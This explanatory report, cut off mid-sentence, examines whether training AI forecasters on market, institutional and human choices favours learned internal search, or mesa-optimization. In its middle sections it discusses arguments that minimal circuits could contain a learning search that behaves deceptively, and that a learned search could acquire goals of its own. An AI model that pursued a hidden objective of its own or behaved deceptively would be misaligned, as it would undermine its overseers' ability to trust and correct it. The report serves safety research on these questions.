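# Does predicting markets, institutions and agents push a model toward internal search?

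## What does it mean for a predictor to contain a search?

In machine learning, a predictor is a model trained to give high probability to what turns out to be the case, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the next word of a document, the price of a share or the winner of an election. Unlike rainfall, prices and election results come from choices, and many of the people and organisations behind those choices make them by search: they list options, judge each against some criterion and take the best. To forecast such results well, a predictor has to get the consequences of these searches right. Training for accuracy might push the model to reproduce the searches internally or to run a search of its own, or it might only produce good rules of thumb. AI safety researchers want to know which happens because a search needs a criterion, and if the search arises during training, no programmer has chosen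 that criterion.

### Training by prediction

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. At each training step, the model receives an input and outputs probabilities. A scoring function compares these with what happened and returns a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, then calculates which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss and shifts each one slightly that way.

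The scoring function is normally a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define the term by the forecaster's expected penalty: a rule is proper if nobody can expect a lower penalty by reporting something other than their real probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report makes the expected penalty higher. Two strictly proper rules recur in work on forecasting. For an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), and a forecast probability p:

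- Log loss is −log p if the event happens and −log(1 − p) if it does not.
- The Brier score is (p − y)², the squared distance between forecast and outcome.

The Brier score rewards honesty because the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecast equals the event's probability. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. When q is 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. The second term contributes 0.21 in both cases. It is noise to the forecaster, and no computation inside the model can remove it.

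What a model learns under such a rule depends on where the right answers come from, and in outcome prediction they come from events in the world. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way in *Future-as-Label*. The model receives a question about an event along with news published up to a cut-off date, writes out some reasoning and ends with a probability. A second model with access to later news determines whether the event took place, and the reward is minus the forecast's log loss. The model makes four attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of the attempts that beat the group's average. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a forecast of 0.8 that a bill will pass gets the same reward whether it rests on a careful reconstruction of what each party in the parliament wants or on how often similar bills pass.

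The choice of proper scoring rule also doesn't fully determine what kind of forecaster training produces. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the same group (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) changed only the rule, keeping the starting model, the questions and the number of training steps fixed. The model trained on the log score gave probabilities that best matched observed frequencies, while the one trained on the Brier score was best at ranking events that happened above events that did not. Both rules have the same ideal answer, but finite training produced somewhat different approximations to it.

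In human imitation, the right answers come from what people did, such as the next word someone wrote or the next chess move someone played. Language models get their first and longest phase of training this way, on large collections of text. Wagner and Abend (2025) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the probabilities a model learns in this phase are probabilities of what people say, which can differ a good deal from the probabilities of events. One of their examples is a coin that lands heads somewhat more than half the time. A model that continues the sentence "the coin landed on" will reproduce the habits of people who write about coins. If the task is instead to name the result and be right as often as possible, the best policy is to answer heads every time. The coin's actual bias appears only if the model states a probability outright. Their other example is the banana, which language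 models tend to describe as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow.

The two kinds of training overlap. A newspaper archive contains election results as well as opinions, so a model that learns to continue news stories also does a little outcome prediction. People also search, so a model that imitates a grandmaster's moves is predicting the product of a search, as is a model that forecasts who will win the game.

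### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

The standard vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements, such as outputs, plans or strategies, that score high on an objective that the system itself represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense because it searches possible parameter settings for ones with low loss. When it is used to train a model, it is called the base optimizer. The trained model is usually not an optimizer. If it is one, with an objective of its own, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they take to mean the opposite of "meta".

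On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. The person who designed it did the searching. The example comes from Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which credits it to a conversation with Abram Demski and adds a second case that is harder to dismiss. Filan's liver is a complicated system without which Filan's bank balance would be far lower, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do instead that would raise the balance further. Yet it is odd to say that the liver is optimizing the bank balance. Any definition based only on how much better things go with the system in place will count the liver as an optimizer.

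Hubinger said on the AI safety research podcast AXRP in 2021 that a model's behaviour in training cannot show whether it searches internally or uses a bundle of heuristics that gives the same answers. A learned heuristic here is a rule, fixed by training, that takes the model from a situation to an answer without comparing options. Hubinger's example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. It looked very much as though it was trying to win, but Hubinger guessed that it mostly ran on heuristics that training had selected because they won games.

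A search and a fixed rule behave differently, if at all, in situations unlike those in training, where only the search can find a new answer. That is a good reason to define search by what happens inside the model, but it also makes the definition hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists, and Filan, in a later review of the bottle-cap post, knew of none that would let someone inspect a system's workings and decide whether it is an optimizer. A plainer definition is enough for the purposes of prediction. Internal search here means a computation inside the model that generates options, evaluates them against a criterion and selects one, though some real networks will be borderline cases.

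### Simulating a search and being one

The question of whether a predictor would "simulate or become a search process" mixes several possibilities. Suppose a purchasing manager compares suppliers each quarter and picks the cheapest one that can deliver on time, and a model has to predict the pick.

The model may have learned that this manager renews with the current supplier nine times in ten, and that the exceptions follow a price rise. These heuristics match the manager's choices without the search the manager does to reach them. Tic-tac-toe is the limiting case because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, simple rules suffice for perfect play. A model could therefore predict a perfect player without any search, even if the player worked hard to find each move.

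The model may instead go through the suppliers, estimate each one's price and delivery date, find the best by the manager's standard, and report that supplier as the likely choice. This is a simulated search, because the model contains the options, the criterion and the selection, but the criterion is the manager's and the model uses the result to predict what the manager will do. If it were modelling a foolish manager, it would report a foolish choice.

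A model can also select its own outputs by search. It generates several candidate forecasts, rates each one against an objective, and outputs the highest-rated one. The objective might be expected accuracy, or something that only correlated with accuracy during training.

Only this last model is a mesa-optimizer without qualification. The 2019 paper's wording is slightly ambiguous about simulated search, since a model that simulates the manager does search internally through a space of options. But Hubinger and colleagues define the mesa-objective as the criterion by which the model selects among possible outputs, and the manager's taste in suppliers is not that criterion. They do suspect that a model that simulates an optimizer would need little change to become one, because a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. Whether a search used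 for prediction would acquire a goal is a separate question from whether the model contains a search.

### Selection pressure, and a courier

It remains to say what it would mean for a task to "push" a model toward search. Take all models of a given size that may spend a given amount of computation on each prediction. Find the lowest expected loss that any of them can reach with learned heuristics alone, and then the lowest loss once internal search is allowed as well. Selection pressure toward search is the difference:

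**pressure = (best loss with heuristics alone) − (best loss with search allowed)**

This definition of pressure is the report's own. The difference is never negative, because a model that may search doesn't have to, and it is zero wherever heuristics do equally well. It concerns what a model of that size could achieve. Gradient descent may fail to find the better model even when one exists, so positive pressure doesn't guarantee that a search will appear. The argument that varied tasks raise the pressure is separate from this definition.

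Whether a predictor needs to search can depend on exactly what it is asked to predict. Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel three blocks east and two blocks north on an open grid. There are ten shortest routes, all five blocks long, so the predictor can work out a sensible courier's travel time by adding three and two, even if the courier studied a map to choose a route.

Now suppose some streets are closed. A courier on a five-block route has to use one of three street segments to get from the first north–south avenue east of the start to the second. If any two of them are closed, the best route is still five blocks, but if all three are closed, the courier must go around and the best route is seven. The delay depends on the combination of closures, so adding a fixed penalty for each closed street will give the wrong time. A shortest-path search works in general. It numbers the junctions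 by their distance from the courier, first those one open block away, then those two blocks away, and so on until it reaches the destination.

A big enough model could predict travel times without searching, which is why the definition holds size and computing time equal. The rectangle between start and destination contains 17 street segments. If only those segments can close, a table can store the travel time for each of the 131,072 combinations of open and closed segments. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model of this kind can never be a mesa-optimizer. For a district of ten blocks by ten, the table would need more than 10⁶⁶ entries.

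Some methods fall between a lookup table and a textbook search and are harder to classify. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to write out shortest paths on graphs of up to ten junctions. The networks were right on 99.42% of test cases, all on graphs absent from training. Yet the researchers found no evidence of a procedure like Dijkstra's algorithm, which builds up distances step by step. Instead, the first layer placed the graph's connections in an abstract space where nearness tracks distance along the graph, and the second layer chose the next junction that lay nearest the target. This method resembles a search because it compares possible next steps by a criterion, but it never lays out alternative routes and weighs them. A task that seems to require a search may therefore be solvable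 with a good learned measure of distance, at least on graphs this small.

So far the courier has taken the best route, but real drivers often do not. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, fitted GPS devices to the cars of residents of Minneapolis–St. Paul and compared their trips with the fastest available routes. About 34% of all trips, and only 13.5% of commutes, followed the fastest route exactly. A model that ran a flawless shortest-path search would thus mispredict most commuters' routes, and if a courier drives by habit, a record of past trips predicts the next turn better. The same search would still often get the arrival time roughly right, because in almost 90% of cases the chosen route took less than five minutes longer than the fastest one. Neither predicting outcomes nor predicting behaviour, then, always calls for more search than the other.

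Predicting some outcomes takes hardly any modelling. To forecast whether a parcel will arrive by noon, a predictor may need only the base rate, the share of past parcels that did. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the meteorological equivalent, called a climatological forecast. For the temperature in Seattle on 4 July, it would use the temperatures recorded there on that date in earlier years. Base rates are also useful in news forecasting. In the training questions that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules, 27% of the events happened. A model that answered 27% every time would average a Brier score of 0.197, better than the 0.25 for a model that always answered 50%.

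The base rate is less useful when the outcome is close. If each block takes two minutes and the courier leaves at nine, the parcel will arrive well before noon by any reasonable route, so a search adds nothing to the forecast. But if the courier leaves at 11:48, a five-block route gets the parcel there at 11:58 and a seven-block route at 12:02, so the forecast depends on whether the third street is closed.

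## Why might predicting optimizers favour an internal search?

The fullest argument that training can produce a search is in Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper, which introduced the word "mesa-optimizer". They were mainly thinking of reinforcement learning, in which a model takes actions and collects rewards. They mention that other kinds of training might also produce mesa-optimizers, but their example is not a forecaster, and only part of their reasoning carries over to forecasting.

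### Searching in training or searching later

Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding a good policy (a complete rule for what to do in each situation) in bits. Each bit halves the set of candidates, so picking one policy from 1,024 takes ten bits. They suppose that each level of performance requires a minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them during training by tuning the model's rules, or the trained model can supply them later by searching when a case comes up.

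Hubinger and colleagues thought that, for most models of the time, it was better to do the optimization during training, because developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it. The result would be a network of finely tuned heuristics. Go, chess and shogi seemed to be exceptions, because the best programs for these games added a hand-written tree search to what the network had learned. They guessed that a network able to play chess well without a hand-written search would have to learn something like a tree search itself. Later work on look-ahead in the chess network Leela bears on this guess.

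They put the difference down to how varied and branching these games are. A rule fixed in training has to work in every case that may arise, while a search only has to find a good answer to the case in hand. Their toy model makes this precise. Suppose a task consists of N kinds of case, each of which needs a completely different policy, and let

- P be the total number of bits that training supplies, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps;
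- x be the number of bits that the trained model supplies by searching each time it meets a case;
- f(x) be the part of P that training uses up in building a search that can supply x bits.

Training spends the rest, P − f(x), on tuning rules. Since no rule helps with more than one kind of case, this remainder splits N ways. The search doesn't split, because the model runs it afresh on whatever case it faces. Each case therefore gets (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning and x bits from search. The best amount of search, x\*, is the value of x that makes the sum largest:

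x\* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

The paper doesn't specify f. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², for example, each extra bit of search takes more of the training budget to build than the one before. The sum is then largest at x = N/2, as long as the budget is large enough.

| Kinds of case (N) | Best x | Bits per case from tuning | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
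| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With ten kinds of case, search adds 0.25% to the total. With 200, it doubles the total, and the whole training budget goes into building the search. Beyond 200, the budget is too small to build a stronger search, so x stays at 100. But tuning alone gives each case fewer bits as N grows, and only 25 at N = 400.

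Whether search helps depends heavily on f. If f(x) = x², a weak search takes very few bits to build, so a little search helps even when N is tiny. If instead no search works until training has used 2,500 bits on its basic parts, search gives a net gain only when N exceeds 100, and a training run that stops halfway through building a search gets no benefit from the bits used on it.

Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model relies on questionable simplifications. N is vague because the same environment can be divided into cases at several levels. For the courier, each city could be a case, or each pattern of closed streets. They also assume that the difficulty of building a search doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same everywhere. Critics disputed this in the online discussion of the paper. For example, finding the longest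 path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network has no loops, so a good search has to exploit the structure of its problem, and training has to supply that knowledge. The reply was that environments differ mostly in how much optimization they require, and less in how hard it is to build an optimizer, but nobody in the exchange had data on this.

### From acting to predicting

In the toy model, a bit of search is valuable because it leads to a better action. A forecaster outputs probabilities, so a bit of search is valuable only to the extent that it reduces the forecaster's loss.

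The number of bits of search a predictor does can equal the number of bits of log loss it removes. Suppose a predictor has to say which of 1,024 possible routes a courier will take. If it has no idea, it gives each route a probability of 1/1,024, and its log loss is ten bits. If the courier always takes the fastest route and the predictor can find that route by search, the loss falls to zero, and the search also counts as ten bits because it selects one route from 1,024.

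In the GPS data from Minneapolis–St. Paul, though, only about 34% of trips followed the fastest route exactly. A predictor that gives the fastest route a probability of 0.34 and spreads the rest evenly has an expected loss of about 7.5 bits. The same search therefore saves 2.5 bits instead of ten, and a heuristic about the driver's habits might save more.

So the argument needs extra assumptions to apply to predictors. The people or organisations must choose by something close to a search, and the predictor must be able to work out their options and their criterion. The ability to find the cheapest supplier doesn't help if the input contains no prices. The choice must also affect the answer to the question, as the courier's route does only when the deadline is close.

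Finally, N counts only the cases that need different *rules*, so the endless variety of events in the news doesn't by itself give a general forecaster a large N. If "the current supplier keeps the contract nine times in ten" works about as well as anything else for thousands of contracts, those contracts count as one case. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make mesa-optimizers less likely by restricting each system to a narrow task. By the same reasoning, widening a forecaster's range of questions increases the pressure toward search only if the new questions need different rules.

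### Short programs and models of people

Search can also have the advantage of being compact. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to output a path through a maze. A path with 1,000 unpredictable two-way junctions takes 1,000 bits to write down, and a longer path takes more. A general procedure for finding a path, such as the junction-numbering search that found the courier's route, stays the same length however long the path is. If training favours short programs, it might produce a model that can solve any maze, even though it only trained on one. The same argument applies to a model that predicts where someone who knows the maze will turn.

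This argument works even with little variety if the preference for short descriptions is strong enough. Hubinger and colleagues see several possible sources for that preference. Developers sometimes penalise large parameters or make parts of a network share them. Even without a penalty, networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones. A model of limited size also has to fit as much performance as it can into its parameters. Evolution had another source, which they call an information funnel. It selected DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly and in far less detail than the brain contains. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each parameter of a network directly.

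Their argument from human modelling is the one most directly about predicting choices. People often optimize, so a model that reasons about people will probably have to reason about optimization, and it could then probably reuse that machinery, as noted earlier, to optimize on its own account. The argument isn't limited to tasks that are openly about people, because a model of human beings is also a good starting point for predicting any data that human beings produced. (Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued, in a similar spirit, that predicting people's text can take more ability than writing it.)

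One objection in the online discussion was that the passage conflates two senses of modelling humans. The first is simulated search, in which a model works out what an optimizer will choose and uses the answer as a fact about the world. In the second, the model itself may come to reason as a person does, with human-like goals, because that is a good way to produce the same outputs. The remark about reusing machinery fits simulated search, but the paper's example fits the second sense, because in it predicting people might require a process like human judgment, "complete with internal motives". The discussion that followed treated the second possibility as speculative, and as more plausible for distinctly human tasks such as writing fiction or judging criminal cases.

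The distinction matters less for whether a predictor contains a search than it does for goals, since the model contains a search either way. The argument is weaker at an earlier step, because the fact that people optimize does not mean a predictor has to reproduce the optimization. The manager compares suppliers carefully, but "renews nine times in ten" can still be a good forecast. The human-modelling argument concerns what a model could do with the search machinery once it had it. Whether that machinery lowers the loss enough to appear depends on the same conditions as before.

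### The cost of running a search

A search takes computing time whenever the model runs it, whereas a heuristic is worked out in advance. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect any penalty on computing time to discourage mesa-optimizers, although they expect a penalty on program length to encourage them.

Most neural networks face a strict version of this penalty. In each forward pass, or run from input to output, a transformer uses a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. The network can do many calculations in parallel within a layer, but it can't complete a calculation in one forward pass if the calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers can carry out.

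A task can require search and still create little selection pressure toward it, if the search takes more sequential steps than the network can run. A game from the discussion of the 2019 paper is an example. Two players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string. After each turn, a computer replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code of 256 bits, and after ten turns player one wins if the first bit is 1. The game was meant to show that heuristics cannot always replace search, and it does. If each game starts from a new random string, the only known way to tell who wins with best play is to search the 1,024 possible lines of play, though the search can skip some of them once it has found a winning move. But each line contains ten hashes in a row, and each hash takes at least 64 rounds of scrambling. A network with a hundred layers almost certainly cannot run 640 rounds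 in sequence, so selection pressure toward search would be close to zero here.

A model that can save intermediate results partly escapes this limit. Hubinger and colleagues call this property statefulness and give the example of a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Language models that write out their reasoning do something similar, because each new word gets its own forward pass and the model can read everything it has written so far. Developers can also attach a hand-written search to a network, as in the Go and chess programs, which should leave less for a learned search to do.

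Hubinger and colleagues offer a conjecture, which they call speculative, about how far the penalty on computation could go. They propose that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates in the longest chain from input to output.

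The idea goes back to a 2018 post, *Open question*, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked the narrower question of whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon". This is an older term for a learned system with goals of its own that solves the problem only because doing so serves those goals. Christiano's example was the smallest circuit that predicts his own behaviour to some level of accuracy. He suspected that it could not be a daemon, because if a daemon has to work out that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and just predict. This is hard to prove because the daemon's computation might be so scrambled that no efficient method could find the smaller circuit inside it.

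*Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) gives a conditional argument that the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive. The argument uses a large set of tasks of the form "classify this image, given these training examples". A table of stored answers grows with each added task, while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the smallest circuit should contain a learning algorithm. That algorithm searches over models and need not choose small or fast ones. If even one task leads it to a model that behaves deceptively, the smallest circuit for the whole set will behave deceptively on that task.

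One commenter doubted the premise, arguing that programmers use machine learning because they can't write down the answer, but the smallest circuit could encode the answer directly. Requiring the circuit to be small should then remove a search along with everything else that isn't needed. Hubinger replied that for some large families of problems, such as finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, it is hard to see what would beat a procedure like gradient descent. Neither side had a proof. A later review of Christiano's post credited it with prompting "a promising framework for a negative answer", which is roughly the current state of the question.

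Hubinger's premise, if true, also counts against the broader conjecture that minimal circuits never optimize. A simpler example also counts against it, on a loose reading. Suppose the input contains price quotes from a hundred suppliers and the task is to name the cheapest. The answer can depend on any of the quotes, and the obvious compact circuit makes 99 comparisons. That comes close to an internal search, although the input supplies the options instead of the model generating them. Minimizing computation removes reasoning that doesn't affect the answer, but not comparisons that the answer depends on.

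### Does gradient descent select for search?

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) used these points about computation to argue against the compression argument. Vendrov concedes that the shortest program for a task is often a search, but only if running time doesn't matter. An extreme case is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs more than 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

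Human programmers tend to write short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, as Vendrov describes it, instead selects parameter settings that give the best approximate answers within fixed limits on sequential steps (perhaps 50), multiplications per step and memory. A search takes up computation and memory that the model could have used for a better policy, so training might well produce a diffuse collection of heuristics. On this view, selection pressure toward search is small for most tasks when model size and computing time are held equal.

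Vendrov sets out several limits to the claim. It concerns only processes that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. Gradient descent could still produce other goal-directed systems, such as a more elaborate version of a thermostat, which compares the actual temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. It could also produce search in domains with few regularities to exploit. Vendrov gives the example of an agent in randomised mazes, which has no shortcuts to use and so loses little by searching.

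In several replies, commenters questioned whether a model must use either pure search or none. One expected networks to learn many heuristics and then a much more efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree, but would not call a program very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent over a huge space and then acted, because most of the work would go into setting up the starting point.

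John Wentworth, whose version of the compression argument Vendrov had quoted, objected to the definition. He counts as general search anything that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In his view, listing candidates one by one is the crudest way to do this, and capable problem-solvers spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov answered that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without trying out candidate answers. Another commenter thought it would include lookup tables, but Wentworth disagreed because a table only works for a small number of problems. Wentworth later added two reasons to expect search. Some heuristics are useful across many problems, and search is recursive, because solving a problem often means solving smaller ones in the same way.

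Much of the dispute is therefore about words, but Vendrov and one commenter also disagreed about which functions training tends to produce. The commenter argued that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible parameter settings, so gradient descent is more likely to land on them. Vendrov thought that gradient descent tends to find functions with a low "norm" (a mathematical measure of size), and these need not have short descriptions. They also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. A commenter considered its move-choosing network the clearest example of a network that searches, even without the tree search that normally surrounds it. Vendrov expected that the network does not search, but was less sure than in other cases because it learns by imitating the results of a search.

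Vendrov's narrow definition is the more useful one for predicting choices, because it is close to the plain definition of internal search as generating, evaluating and selecting. Under that definition, the argument about budgets is persuasive where good heuristics exist, but much less so where the outcome depends on a new combination of details, like the pattern of closed streets. Vendrov offered no experiments, although experiments can address what kind of model gradient descent tends to produce.

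### What transformers learn on artificial search tasks

Even if a search would lower the loss, a model will only learn it if gradient descent can reach it, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it needs a path along which performance keeps rising, at least approximately. There may be no such path if a search brings no benefit until most of its parts are in place. The 2,500 bits of start-up overhead in the toy model are another form of this obstacle. A larger or more flexible model can represent more algorithms, so gradient descent is more likely to find a search if one would help.

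Researchers study reachability by training transformers to find paths through graphs, which are sets of points with connections between them. They can create as many examples as they like and control how far ahead the model has to look.

Transformers can, in principle, carry out a search. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) gives explicit parameter settings with which a transformer reproduces standard search strategies one step at a time. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove something similar for depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the target or a dead end, then backs up to try another. Two layers are enough if the network writes down each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, the network can also check which points lie within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps before it chooses a branch, which is three steps for four layers and 33 for eight.

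Whether training produces an internal search can depend on the training data. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small six-layer transformers to name the next point on a path through a graph from a start to a goal. When they generated the training graphs by a simple random method, most examples needed only one or two steps of look-ahead, and the resulting model did poorly on examples that needed five. They also designed a set of training graphs so that shortcuts didn't help and every depth of look-ahead was equally common. The model trained on this set was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind.

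Saparov and colleagues also examined the trained network's internal workings and found that it kept, for every point in the graph in parallel, a set of the points reachable from there. Each layer merged these sets into larger ones, so the range of the search could grow exponentially with the number of layers. This procedure determines which options lead to the goal and chooses among them accordingly, but it does not explore one path at a time, which is what the word "search" suggests. Training succeeded less often on larger graphs, and adding parameters did not help.

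Harder training examples can push a model toward heuristics instead of search. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve it for graphs up to 3^L steps across, which is 27 steps for three layers. If most of the training graphs are within this range, the model learns the correct algorithm. Larger graphs push it toward a crude heuristic based on how many connections each point has. When Ye and colleagues removed the oversized graphs, ordinary transformers learned the exact algorithm too. This weakens any simple argument that the difficulty of forecasting favours internal search, because outcomes that depend on more deliberation than the model can reproduce may strengthen its heuristics instead.

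Success at such a task does not prove that the model searches. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalization on graphs of separate chains. The suggested explanation is that grids fit easily into a low-dimensional space, where the model can infer from their positions whether two points are connected, while the chains do not. The shortest-path networks described earlier, which relied on a learned measure of distance, seem to have avoided search in a similar way.

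*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) is the study closest to a forecaster's situation, because its models learn from final answers alone. Each graph is a star with several equally long branches. The model sees the list of connections and the target at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. Nothing near the centre reveals the answer. Each model trains on graphs of a single depth, so it cannot learn easier cases first, and it has to answer in one forward pass.

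A small eight-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to handle branches three steps long but failed at four. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are large pretrained language models, reached five steps after further training on the task. At six steps they did no better than guessing, even though a six-step graph with two branches has only 13 points. Xu and colleagues could not train GPT-5.4 further, but it handled seven steps when they included a few worked examples in its prompt.

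The training curves fit the worry about reachability. The models first learned the heuristic of naming any neighbour of the centre, then either found the complete method or stayed at chance. Models that had learned on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps, even though training directly on eight-step graphs had failed completely. The models were therefore capable of the longer computation, but gradient descent had not found it from final answers alone.

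A star graph arguably tests something easier than search. The small transformer seems to have solved most of its graphs by working back from the target, and each point on that path has only one predecessor, so there are no alternatives to compare. If a chain of six lookups is hard to learn by gradient descent, a chain of six comparisons should be at least as hard. The training objective may be part of the problem. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) presents a proof that, in a simplified setting, training a model to predict several upcoming words at once produces a circuit that works backwards from the goal, while training it to predict only the next word does not.

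Models can search much better when they write out the steps. When Xu and colleagues trained models on examples that spelled out the backtracking, the models solved 20-step graphs, the deepest ones tried, after only 20 training updates. Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient-based training on suitably chosen written examples teaches a two-layer transformer depth-first search that also works on new graphs. But Saparov and colleagues found that their models still struggled on larger graphs even when they could write out intermediate steps. In each of these experiments, the researchers supplied the procedure, so the models did not have to discover it.

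Training on real outcomes falls between these set-ups. A forecaster learns only whether its final answer was good, as the star-graph models do, but it trains on questions of many depths. It may therefore be able to build a longer search out of shorter ones, provided that the deeper questions are common enough. A forecaster built from a language model has also been trained on many passages in which people list and weigh their options, and the model in *Future-as-Label* writes out its reasoning before it gives a probability. If training on outcomes leads to a long search, these experiments suggest that it is more likely to happen in the written reasoning than inside a single forward pass.

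## Can a market be forecast without modelling its participants' choices?

A search lowers a predictor's loss only if no method that takes less computation gives the same answer. Such a method often exists when people are trying to bring about a result, and Eliezer Yudkowsky describes one in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky could not say what move the chess champion Garry Kasparov would make in a given position, and he would guess the same move for a weaker grandmaster. He would still expect Kasparov to beat the weaker player.

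### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. Most forecasts work forward from the present, as a model of the solar system does. Some problems have a formula that skips ahead, but unlike the airport forecast, the formula also gives every state in between. For example, if a coin starts on heads and is turned over every minute, it shows heads after any even number of minutes and tails after any odd number.

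To make that forecast, Yudkowsky has to know that the friend wants to get him to his flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there. He doesn't have to list the possible routes or choose among them.

This works when the question is whether someone will reach a goal that is easily within their ability. It works less well when two capable people want opposite things. In chess, both players want to win, so the forecast depends on the difference in their skill. The Elo rating system converts a lead of d rating points into an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who is 400 points ahead should average 0.91 per game. For equally rated players the formula gives 0.5, and a forecaster who wants to do better needs other information, such as the position on the board.

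Unpredictable steps can also lead to a predictable result when nobody has a goal. In a thousand tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that someone who knows the probability of each bounce in a pinball machine can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. The commenter thought Kasparov was different, because probabilities for his individual moves would not be enough to predict the result without knowing that he wants to win. Correct probabilities for both players' moves in every position would in fact be enough, but no one could compile them. Knowing the goal lets us predict the result without them.

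Forecasters can use both kinds of shortcut in markets. The fact that every trader wants a profit suggests that easy profits won't last. If a share costs £10 on one exchange and £11 on another, traders will buy on the first and sell on the second until the gap has nearly closed, and a forecaster can predict this without knowing who will trade or when. The forecaster can't use the same fact to predict whether a share will rise, because each trade has a buyer and a seller. Other regularities in markets come from the rules of trading and are more like the coin tosses.

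### Copying the price

The simplest shortcut is to use the current price. Traders have already read the news and compared their options before buying or selling, so the price reflects much of what their searches found. Suppose a contract pays £1 if a bill becomes law and trades at 70p. Leaving aside fees and traders' attitudes to risk, a predictor that sees this price can give the bill a 0.7 probability of becoming law without modelling the legislators.

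If a model is given the market price, search can improve its forecast only by capturing what the price leaves out. If bills priced at 70p pass 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Suppose that modelling the parties makes it possible to separate these bills into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance of passing and the other with a 60% chance. The expected score is then 0.20, so the extra computation, including any simulated search, improves it by only 0.01. A model without the price could gain much more from the same computation, so selection pressure toward search depends heavily on what is in the input.

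A market price can't reflect everything that traders could find out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that if it did, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would do any. They thought that markets might settle close to efficiency, with just enough error left to pay for the research. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* argues that markets may be less efficient than that. When even informed traders barely do better than chance, it is hard to tell experts from quacks, and people who follow the crowd can drive prices further from the truth. The paper favours the view of the economist Fischer Black, who thought that a price might be off by a factor of two.

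An inaccurate price can still be hard to predict. A share that trades at twice its real worth might fall next week or in ten years. Estimating the share's worth does little to help a model forecast next week's price unless the model can also predict when other traders will act on the mispricing.

### Exchange rates and economic theory

*Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) is the classic comparison of economic theory with simply copying the current price. It tested three structural models, which are sets of equations derived from a theory of how an economy works. The models explained the dollar's exchange rate by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also used trade balances. The paper compared their forecasts with those of a random walk, which predicts that every future exchange rate will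 equal today's.

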